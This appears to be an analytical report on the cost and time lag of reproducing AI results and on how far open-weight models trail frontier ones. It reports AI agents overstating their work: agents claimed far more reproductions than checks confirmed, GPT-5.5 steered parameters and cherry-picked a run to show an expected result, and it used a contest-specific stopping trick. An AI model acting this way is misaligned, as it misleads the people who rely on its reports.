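An agent can save a student most of the programming, but the student still needs to know enough to check whether the reproduction succeeded. The agents claimed to have reproduced 128 results, but the checks confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 was especially unreliable, with 43 claims and 10 confirmed results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, reporting 19 when it had reproduced 27.

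In a much larger exercise in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, invited the public to check papers from ICML, another major machine learning conference, and gave 750 people GPU credit. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants using coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim examined in 266, or 12%.

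The judges also found a false or disputed claim in 23% of the papers, so a failed reproduction isn't always the fault of whoever attempted it. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence either way, especially because many participants tested the claims only at a small scale or lacked materials that the authors hadn't released.

### Learning to fill in the gaps

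Agents might get better at this work with practice. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) made 310 practice tasks, called Replica, from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, they blanked out one graph of results and asked the agent to recreate it by running the experiment. The agent had 60 minutes and a seventh of an H200, a GPU similar to the H100 but with more memory. If the original experiment was too big to run within those limits, the agent had to design a smaller one that tested the same claim.

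Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, that directs a stronger coding agent, GPT-5.5. After training on 242 of the tasks, all in machine learning, it outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of them. Its results on 68 unseen tasks from papers applying AI to science are more informative. It beat both on 60% of those, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

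One task shows what the training changed. A 2002 paper reported that a network could learn to produce a regular rhythm, but at first the agents couldn't get such a network to train. GPT-5.5 on its own chose starting parameters that steered the network towards the rhythm, then picked a version that happened to show the right result. When Faraday's coding agent tried to set the parameters by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly.

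The scores are less certain than the percentages make them appear. A language model assigned them, and in one check its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts (a correlation of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experts agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.30. The check deliberately used cases on which two automated judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary cases may be higher. The scores also compare agents with one another and don't measure how many graphs an agent reproduced correctly.

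All the agents did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suggest that newer experiments need more computing and that the models' training data contains less about them. If so, agents should be most useful for the famous older results that people have in mind when they talk about a student's week of work, since the training data will include many explanations of those results and often several working programs.

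Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan (2026) gave coding agents three hours on consumer hardware to build a program that learns Connect Four by playing against itself, using the method of Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. In seven of eight trials, the best agent's program, moving first, beat a solver that calculates the best move exactly. No agent could do this reliably in January 2026.

Connect Four is far easier than Go. It has about 4.5 trillion positions, and mathematicians have known since 1988 that the player who moves first can always win. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and nobody has solved it on a full-size board. The experiment shows that an agent can implement AlphaZero's method in an afternoon. Jang spent a few thousand dollars on his rebuild, which suggests that reaching AlphaGo's strength would take much more computing.

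### Converting an agent's bill into human time

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives a rough idea of how much human work an agent can replace. The agent has to rewrite an entire program without seeing the original code and match its output exactly. One of the 25 programs is gotree, a set of biology tools with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rewrite it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

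With a 40-hour week and the wage of $150 an hour that METR uses for speedrun entrants, the comparison is:

| | Engineer, low estimate | Engineer, high estimate | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 80 | 680 | 14 |
| Cost | $12,000 | $102,000 | $251 |

The agent therefore did an hour's worth of human work for $0.37 to $3.14. At those rates, replacing all 40 hours in the student's week would cost $15 to $126, leaving at least $210 of the $336 budget for training.

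This is an optimistic estimate for a reproduction. The human time is a judgement, since Epoch AI didn't report timing anyone on the task, and gotree is one of the agents' best results. Other programs cost more, or the agents failed to rebuild them. One attempt at a larger program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Gotree is also open source, so the model may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised programs and found that agents rebuilt some that weren't flagged and failed on some that were, which suggests that memorisation wasn't the main reason for their success.

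A bigger difficulty is that MirrorCode tests software development, not research. The agent can run the original program as often as needed and compare outputs at every step. Someone reproducing a paper may have only a final score, and may need a long training run to tell whether a change helped. RECLAIM's rates are a better guide for a paper without code, while MirrorCode is closer to the case where the student has a working example to compare against.

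### Improving on known work

Agents are much less impressive on problems nobody has solved yet. METR measures this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human labour would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people for the same money only below that budget.

Suppose an agent finds a 1% speed-up for $500 and then gets stuck, while people need $2,500 for every 1%. With $500, the agent is ahead, because people would gain only 0.2%. With $5,000, people would gain 2% and the agent would still have 1%. The horizon is $2,500, the budget at which both reach 1%.

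METR's figure of $2,500 for each 1% gain in the speedrun rests on two estimates. The two entrants had spent about 140 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. The language model's estimates for all the records, which METR raised because they were too low, came to about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours comes to $2,400, which METR rounds up.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, a training time of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs. The two strongest models did find real improvements:

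| Model | Speed-up after re-testing | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | If it costs $2,500 | If it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work, which is the least certain number in the calculation. METR also included computing in the agents' costs, where it made up about 70% to 90% of the total for most agents, but left it out of the human costs. METR thinks a less wasteful set-up would save money but wouldn't change the results much, because the agents were running out of ideas.

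Some of the gains were also of little use to anyone else. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped training part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, a trick tuned too closely to this one contest. The maintainer described the agents' work as mostly "fiddling with knobs", but liked some of the changes, including a faster way of loading data.

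METR tested agents working alone, so its results don't measure how much agents help a person who chooses the ideas. The results also date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

In the speedrun, catching up cost much less than moving ahead. Each 1% improvement took around $200 of labour up to about the 19th record, while entrants were mostly importing published methods, and about $2,500 after that. The student in the student-week test only has to catch up, and what an agent remembers from training can help with that. When METR started some runs from the contest's 12th record, it found signs that the models had seen later solutions in their training data. This spoiled the runs as a test of invention, but the same knowledge would help a student reproduce a known result.

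## How to calculate the lag for a given budget

If the cost of repeating a result falls by the same factor every year, the reproduction lag depends on three numbers: the original cost (C), the student's budget (B) and the yearly factor (r). After t years the price is

price after t years = C ÷ rᵗ

The student can afford the result once this price has fallen to B, which happens when rᵗ = C ÷ B. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the lag in years:

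lag = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln r

GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and that cost then fell by an average factor of 2.5 a year. For a student with $1,000, the lag is ln(43,000 ÷ 1,000) ÷ ln(2.5) = 3.76 ÷ 0.916, or about 4.1 years. With $100, the lag is about 6.6 years.

The lag depends on the logarithm of the budget, so even a much larger budget shortens it only modestly. When r is 2.5, doubling the budget always saves about nine months, and multiplying it by ten saves two and a half years. Errors in the original cost have an equally small effect. If that cost is four times too high, the estimated lag is 1.5 years too long. An error in r matters more for long lags, because it changes every lag by the same percentage. Lowering r from 2.5 to 2 makes every lag 32% longer.

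### Testing the formula on known cases

Karpathy trained a model of GPT-2's size for $672 in July 2024, 5.4 years after OpenAI announced GPT-2. For that budget, the formula gives a lag of 4.5 years.

Most of the error comes from treating r as constant. The cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.2 a year until July 2024 and 4.2 a year after that, so the average of 2.5 is too high for the earlier period. The date of the run may also overstate the lag, because a price is recorded only when someone attempts the run. If someone could have done the same run for $672 in early 2024, the true lag was shorter than 5.4 years and the formula's error was smaller than it appears.

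GPT-2 is also a weak test because r was estimated from GPT-2's own prices. GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model from May 2020, is a more independent test. Training its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. At the 2019 rental price of Google's TPU boards and 30% utilisation, this computation would have cost about $5.6 million, though OpenAI may have paid more or less.

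Two companies later trained models meant to match GPT-3. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022. Cottier and colleagues quote its training log, which records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. In September 2022, Venigalla and Li projected in *Mosaic LLMs* that MosaicML, which sold software for training models, could reach GPT-3's quality for about $450,000. In June 2023, MosaicML released MPT-30B, which it presented as a model of that quality. Its chief executive put the training cost at $700,000, according to VentureBeat's *MosaicML challenges OpenAI with its new open source language model*.

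| Target | Reproduction | Price | Lag from the formula, r = 2.5 | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Karpathy, July 2024 | $672 | 4.5 years | 5.4 years |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | $1.98 million | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| GPT-3 | MosaicML's projection, September 2022 | $450,000 | 2.7 years | 2.3 years |
| GPT-3 | MPT-30B, June 2023 | $700,000 | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |

For all three models that somebody actually trained, the formula gives a date eight to eleven months too early. The only case that came sooner than the formula's date was a projection. The errors may be because the formula leaves out the time a team needs to notice a result, decide to copy it and train the model, but their similarity could easily be a coincidence. VentureBeat's article gives GPT-3's cost as tens of millions of dollars, and if it was $20 million, the formula gives 3.7 years for MPT-30B, which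 is too late.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4 on a student's budget

The price has to fall much further to fit a student's budget, so the choice of r matters more. One way to choose r is to multiply the yearly gain in operations per dollar by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. A cautious estimate is about 2.1, from the 30% hardware gain and the 1.6-fold efficiency gain found in small training runs. A 50% hardware gain and the 2.8-fold efficiency gain estimated across many language models give about 4.2.

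Other projections are near the upper figure. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, projected that the cost of training a model of any given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, which implies an r of 4. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use a factor of at least 4 a year and calculate that a $1 billion workload would cost just under $1,000 after ten years. Their factor is for running AI systems, so it supports an r of 4 for training only indirectly, but they also cite training efficiency gains of 3 to 6 times a year.

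The price of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is uncertain. Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million for the final run, counting energy and the value that the hardware lost during the run. Their estimates from cloud rents are about twice as high on average, which would make it roughly $80 million. The rental figure is the better one here because the student also rents. With $336, the price of one GPU for a week, the lags are:

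| Result | Original cost | r = 2 | r = 2.5 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | $43,000 | 7.0 years | 5.3 years | 3.5 years |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | $5.6 million | 14.0 years | 10.6 years | 7.0 years |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $80 million | 17.9 years | 13.5 years | 8.9 years |

By these estimates, a student could train an equivalent of GPT-3 between 2027 and 2034, and of GPT-4 between 2032 and 2041. The early dates may be too early, because the slowest rate in the table best fits the result for GPT-2. The first recorded run to match GPT-2 for less than $336 was Karpathy's $288 run in October 2025, 6.7 years after GPT-2's release.

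The cost of reproducing larger models may fall faster, since some efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million in December 2024. Assuming it matches GPT-4, the cost fell by a factor of 3.0 a year if GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, or 4.4 a year if it cost $80 million. This is one comparison over less than two years, and the efficiency gains could shrink as the runs get smaller.

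The lag also depends on how cost is defined, though less than it depends on r. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for deciding which activities to count. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million, and that buying the hardware outright cost $800 million. CNAS cites a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company spent $100 million, which may include earlier experiments. With r at 2.5, the lag is 12.8 years for the $40 million estimate, 13.8 for Altman's figure and 16.0 for the purchase price. The purchase price is a poor choice for C because OpenAI could use the chips again.

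The formula also works for much richer followers. CNAS estimated that developers limited to older chips by US export controls could face a tenfold cost penalty by 2027. It also estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight to nine months, which gives an r of 2.5 to 2.8 before counting hardware improvements. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes 2.2 to 2.5 years to close, which is consistent with CNAS's conclusion that such developers would be two to three years behind. A student is much further behind because the spending gap is a factor of hundreds of thousands.

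### When frontier budgets keep growing

So far C has been the fixed cost of one past result. But each new frontier model tends to cost more than the last, so the distance between the student and the frontier changes over time. The extension below, which is this report's own calculation, assumes that the best result at each date is also the most expensive, and that its cost grows by a constant factor g each year.

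Let F be the cost of a frontier model today. A frontier model from L years ago cost F ÷ gᴸ when it was new, and the price of repeating it has since fallen by a factor of rᴸ. Repeating it today therefore costs

F ÷ (g × r)ᴸ

Setting this equal to the student's budget gives

L = ln(F ÷ B) ÷ (ln g + ln r)

A year from now F will be g times larger, which adds ln g to the top of the fraction. The lag therefore lengthens each calendar year by

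ln g ÷ (ln g + ln r)

With g = 2.4 and r = 2.5, this is 0.876 ÷ 1.792 = 0.49, or about half a year. Each year, the student gets access to results that are only about six months newer.

The value g = 2.4 comes from Cottier and colleagues, who looked at 41 models that were among the ten largest training runs when they came out. The cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimating the cost from cloud rental prices instead gave 2.5. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices are harder to estimate, raised the rate to about 3.

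Later estimates include both higher and lower figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other estimates, since training compute has grown fivefold a year while chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold, and 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4. However, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the most expensive run and finds that its cost had grown only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. This estimate depends on just two models, and developers publish little about their largest runs, so a more expensive one could be missing. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 3.5, but it cites Cottier and colleagues, so it is not an independent measurement.

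Company accounts show faster growth. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, which can grow even if training runs don't get more expensive.

| | r = 2 | r = 2.5 | r = 4 |
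|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2 | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.0 months |
| g = 2.4 | 6.7 months | 5.9 months | 4.6 months |
| g = 3.5 | 7.7 months | 6.9 months | 5.7 months |

The table shows how much the lag grows per calendar year, which is between four and eight months across the widest plausible range for g and r. Growth in spending may slow, which would reduce this figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building up computing faster would require dramatic economic changes. Individual developers could still increase their spending for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

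The student will wait longer for today's frontier results than the number of years they are behind. Suppose the most expensive run of mid-2026 would cost $800 million to rent, ten times the estimate for GPT-4. With g = 2.4 and r = 2.5, a student with $336 in mid-2026 can afford the frontier results of mid-2018 and is 8.2 years behind. The wait for a model as good as the one from 2026 is ln(800,000,000 ÷ 336) ÷ ln(2.5), or 16 years. The wait is longer because the 2018 model cost far less to begin with than the 2026 model did.

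GPT-2 came out after mid-2018, and $336 is already enough to reproduce it. It was cheap to train for its time, since the largest runs of early 2019 cost about $1 million under the same assumptions. A famous result can therefore have a much shorter lag than the most expensive training run of the same year.

### Human time and data

Being able to pay for the computing doesn't help a student who can't write the program in a week or get the data. Each of these limits has its own lag, and the student has to wait for the longest:

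reproduction lag = the longest of the computing lag, the human-time lag and the data lag

Computing power is the limit for GPT-3. Training code and large collections of web text are public, but the 2022 recipe by Venigalla and Li would still need about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, this would take an H100 about 77,000 hours and cost $154,000 at $2 an hour. Later improvements in methods and data would lower the cost, but it would have to fall more than 450-fold to reach $336.

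**Human time** was the constraint on Leahy's 2019 attempt to reproduce GPT-2. Google lent the computers, but the project took about 200 hours of work, five times what the student-week test allows.

**Data** can be the limit even when the other two hardly matter. The original images for the 1989 digit reader appear to be lost, so a student who had to match its score on them could not do so. Allowing an equivalent test removes this obstacle.

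The formula applies only to the computing lag, because the other two don't shrink at a steady rate. The data lag ends when somebody publishes a suitable dataset. Human time falls suddenly when working code appears, and may not fall at all without it. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) estimated what made earlier attempts to reproduce 255 papers faster or slower. The year of the attempt had no clear effect, but papers rated excellent for readability took less than a quarter as long to reproduce as otherwise similar papers. All of those attempts came before AI agents could write much of the code.

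Students can also save time by spending part of the budget on an agent to do the programming. At $126, the upper estimate given earlier, this lengthens the computing lag by about six months when r is 2.5. It is worth doing if programming would otherwise have been the longest delay.

### Ways the estimate can go wrong

An average lag taken only from successful reproductions is too short, because it leaves out the hardest results, which nobody has reproduced. When a patient is still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers record that the patient survived at least that long, which statisticians call a censored observation. A result from 2020 that still fails the student-week test in 2026 should likewise count as a lag of more than six years.

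Suppose there are six results. Students reproduced three of them after 2, 4 and 5 years. The other three are 3, 7 and 9 years old, and no student has managed them yet. The calculation goes through the successes in order and counts only the results that had lasted that long without being reproduced:

| Years since the result | Results still being followed | Reproduced at this point | Estimated share not yet reproduced |
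|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 63% × 2/3 = 42% |

The three-year-old result drops out before the second row because nobody knows what will happen to it in its fourth year. The share falls below half at 5 years, so the median lag is 5 years. The median of the three successes alone is 4 years.

In Raff's data, half of the 90 successful reproductions with known dates took 53.5 days or less from start to finish. If the 93 papers that Raff failed to reproduce are included, only about a quarter of the attempts had succeeded within that time. The mean for the successes was 218.8 days, since a few took years. These are calendar days, so they don't reliably measure hours of work. Raff had no dates for the failures and assumed that each had taken 218.8 days, but using 53.5 days instead led to similar conclusions.

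Counting a failed reproduction as one that hasn't succeeded yet also assumes that more time would help. That is reasonable if the model is still too expensive to reproduce, but not if the original result was wrong.

**Relying on famous results.** Using GPT-2's r for a less popular result will probably give too short a lag, because fewer people have tried to make that result cheaper. The recorded lag for an obscure result can also be too long. If nobody tries to reproduce it for ten years, its recorded lag will be ten years, even if a student could have done it after three.

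**Treating r as constant.** Hardware improves in bursts. Epoch AI's average of 1.49 a year since 2023 combines almost no improvement up to mid-2024 with a rough doubling as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* that 2.5 a year was probably an underestimate for GPT-2. By 9 March the price had dropped from $73 to $43, which raised the average since 2019 to about 2.7.

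When the rate of decline changes, it is better to calculate each period separately. For a $100 budget, the cost of reproducing GPT-2 had to fall 430-fold. It fell 64-fold in the first 5.4 years, leaving a further 6.7-fold drop. At the later rate of 4.2-fold a year, that takes another 1.3 years, for a total of 6.7 years. The simple formula gives a similar figure, 6.6 years, because the cost reached $100 near the end of the period used to calculate the average. The formula is less accurate for budgets in the middle, such as $672, and for dates beyond the record.

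A looser passing score shortens the lag. In the earlier bird example, the student training from scratch fell four points short of the original accuracy, and the lag was 13 years. Under Adam Mickiewicz University's 10% margin, the same attempt would pass, and the lag would be at most ten years.

For MosaicML's $450,000 projection, Venigalla and Li loosened the standard in another way, by defining quality as the loss that a scaling law predicted. They put GPT-3's size and training data into the Chinchilla formula and got a loss of 2.078. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 610 billion training tokens, the formula gave 2.071, which is slightly better, and training would take 65% less computation. They said they had not finished training that model. The $700,000 later reported for MPT-30B is about 1.6 times the projected price, a difference equal to roughly half a year of falling costs.

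### A step-by-step procedure

The steps below use GPT-3 as an example, for a student who trains from scratch with $336 and may use an AI agent.

1. **Choose the result and the passing score.** Write down the test, the original score and the margin allowed before looking at any prices. For GPT-3, this could be its published average on a fixed set of standard tests, with no margin.
2. **Set the student's conditions.** Decide on the budget and on whether the student may use pretrained models, outputs from stronger models or agents. Here the agent costs $126, which leaves $210 for computing.
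3. **Allow for failed runs.** Divide the computing budget by the number of full runs the student is likely to need. With two runs, B is $105.
4. **Estimate the original cost on the same basis.** The student's budget pays for rented chips, so C should be the rental price of the original final run. For GPT-3, utilisation between 20% and 46% gives $3.6 million to $8.3 million, with $5.6 million as the middle estimate.
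5. **Choose a low, middle and high value of r.** Take them from results of similar size and popularity where possible. Otherwise, multiply a hardware factor by an efficiency factor. The values here are 2, 2.5 and 4.
6. **Calculate the range.** The middle estimate is ln(5,600,000 ÷ 105) ÷ ln(2.5) = 11.9 years. The lower cost with the fastest fall in price gives 7.5 years, and the higher cost with the slowest fall gives 16.3.
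7. **Check human time and data.** Estimate when the work first fits into 40 hours, and when suitable data becomes public. If either date is later than the computing estimate, use it instead. For GPT-3, both come earlier, so the answer is still about 12 years after May 2020, or 2032, with a range from late 2027 to 2036.
8. **Compare the estimate with actual attempts.** A success gives an upper limit on the lag, because somebody might have managed it sooner. If nobody has succeeded, record the result's present age as a minimum and keep it in any average.

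## How many months widely available models trail the best ones

On the middle estimate above, a student with $336 who trains a model from scratch won't match GPT-3, a model from 2020, until about 2032, but can already download a far more capable model for free. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K2.6, which outscores GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from August 2025, on Epoch AI's combined scale of capability.

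The availability lag is much shorter than the reproduction lag because people who use a released model don't have to pay to train it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, the previous version, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $11 million. By the reproduction lag formula, with prices falling 2.5-fold a year, a student would wait about 11 years for that cost to fall to $336. Moonshot paid for the training and gave the parameters away, so the availability lag depends mainly on how quickly one well-funded company can catch up with another.

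### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is the cheap way to change what a downloaded model does. Suppose a hospital wants a model that turns doctors' notes into letters to patients. It collects a few thousand notes, each paired with a good letter, and training runs as usual, with the loss calculated on every token of the letter. A few thousand examples can be enough because the model starts with a good grasp of grammar and many facts. Developers keep each change to the parameters small, because heavy training on one task can damage abilities the model already had.

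Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 at 30% utilisation could do that in 24 minutes for about 80 cents.

Writing good examples takes people much longer. Distillation gets them from a stronger model instead:

1. Collect prompts, such as maths problems with known answers.
2. Have the stronger model solve each problem, and save its full working.
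3. Throw away the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
4. Fine-tune the weaker model on the rest.

Training on the stronger model's written working gives the weaker model far more guidance than training on a bare answer, because the loss covers every token of the working. A developer who has the stronger model's parameters can also train the weaker model to match the probabilities that the stronger one gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually can't do this because they see only its text.

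Stanford researchers made the method famous with Alpaca, which they released in March 2023. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on this data in three hours, for less than $100. In the team's own blind comparison, Alpaca's answer won 90 times and the OpenAI model's won 89 times.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) disputed what such comparisons meant in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the fine-tuned models hardly improved unless the training examples covered the same kind of task. The models had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its knowledge. Gudibande and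 colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

By 2025 the starting models were much better. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. According to Epoch AI, the original Qwen model scored 47.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the fine-tuned version scored 59.6%. That almost matched the 60.0% scored by OpenAI's o1-mini, which was released less than five months earlier.

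The $14 excludes both what Alibaba and Google spent on their models and the work of choosing 1,000 questions from about 59,000. Some of the gain came from forcing the model to keep reasoning when it would have stopped, which is separate from distillation. Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size had already reached 56.0% in November 2024. DeepSeek distilled its much larger R1 into a model of that size, which scored 62.0% in January 2025, so the stronger model's answers may have added only the last few points.

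Evidence from 2026 on how much distillation narrows the gap is indirect. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives distillation as a reason leading laboratories can't keep their advances to themselves, but doesn't measure its effect.

Estimates of training computation leave room for distillation to have a large effect. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, it would explain a 2.3-fold reduction in computation over that time, leaving a factor of about five unexplained. Distillation could account for some of that, but so could tuning to the tests or waste in GPT-5's training. Epoch AI also labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

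### One scale from many tests

Measuring a lag over several years requires a score that distinguishes between models throughout that period. A single test can't provide one, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues give each model one number, its capability, and each test two numbers, its difficulty and its slope. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is

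score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 158 should score 83%. Models at 180 and 190 have expected scores of 99.8% and nearly 100%, which are too close to show which model is more capable. With a steeper slope, scores climb from low to high over a smaller range of capability.

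The software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests. If model A took tests 1 and 2 and model B took tests 2 and 3, test 2 links them, and their other results help place tests 1 and 3 on the same scale.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. MPT-30B, which MosaicML presented as a match for GPT-3, scores about 100, and the first version of GPT-4 scores 126.

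A single number makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI compared 15 tests and found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means every test ranks the models identically. The median correlation between a test and the index was 0.90, but that is partly circular because the index uses those tests. With a correlation of 0.73, a model can easily be strong in mathematics and weak in something else, and the index can't correct for developers who train towards the tests it contains.

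### Reading the lag off a chart

A chart with dates along the bottom and ECI scores up the side shows the lag. One stepped line tracks the best score so far among all models, and another tracks the best among open-weight models. The horizontal distance between the lines at a given score is the lag in months, and the vertical distance on a given date is the gap in points.

Kimi K2.6 raised the highest open-weight score to 151.6 on 20 April 2026. GPT-5 had scored only 150.0, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model came out, which is why published figures are usually averages over a period.

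The result also depends on how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI randomly resamples its collection of test results many times and recalculates every score. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This threshold is generous to open models, because one that is probably a little worse can still count as level.

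All of these measurements give the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. Nobody knows yet how long open models will take to match today's best closed ones.

### What the measurements found

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied far more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. The gap closed in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

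Epoch AI's next estimate, in May 2026, was that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. This isn't good evidence that they had fallen further behind, because four months is well within the earlier range and the method had changed from averaging the lag over score levels to averaging it over days.

Dropping the 5% rule, so that an open model has to score strictly higher, raises the lag in the second study from four months to six. The vertical gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months. Six or seven months is therefore the better estimate of how long an open model takes to score as high as a given closed one, since the four-month figure is only the time until the difference becomes hard to detect.

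The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result with its own tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the best open-weight model of June 2026 performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Cloutier and colleagues tested the same pair on software and research tasks and also found a six-month gap. In their tests, Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

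Cloutier and colleagues also argue that open models catch up in half the time with each new generation of AI. Their trend covers only three generations, and they chose a few tests and leading models to represent each, which can greatly affect the measured lag. On their tests, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model had matched it on several other tests after 4.3 months.

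The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The higher one comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The results also don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking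 skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

AISI warned that the narrower gap might not last, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in April 2026. Consistent with that warning, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. However, the difference from AISI's figure could also come from the tests, since Epoch AI's cyber index uses about fifteen, mostly of writing working exploits.

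### Public and private tests

An analysis of 17 tests in 2026 found that how far open models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on whether the test questions are public. It set score thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. The lag was four to six months on the nine public tests and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

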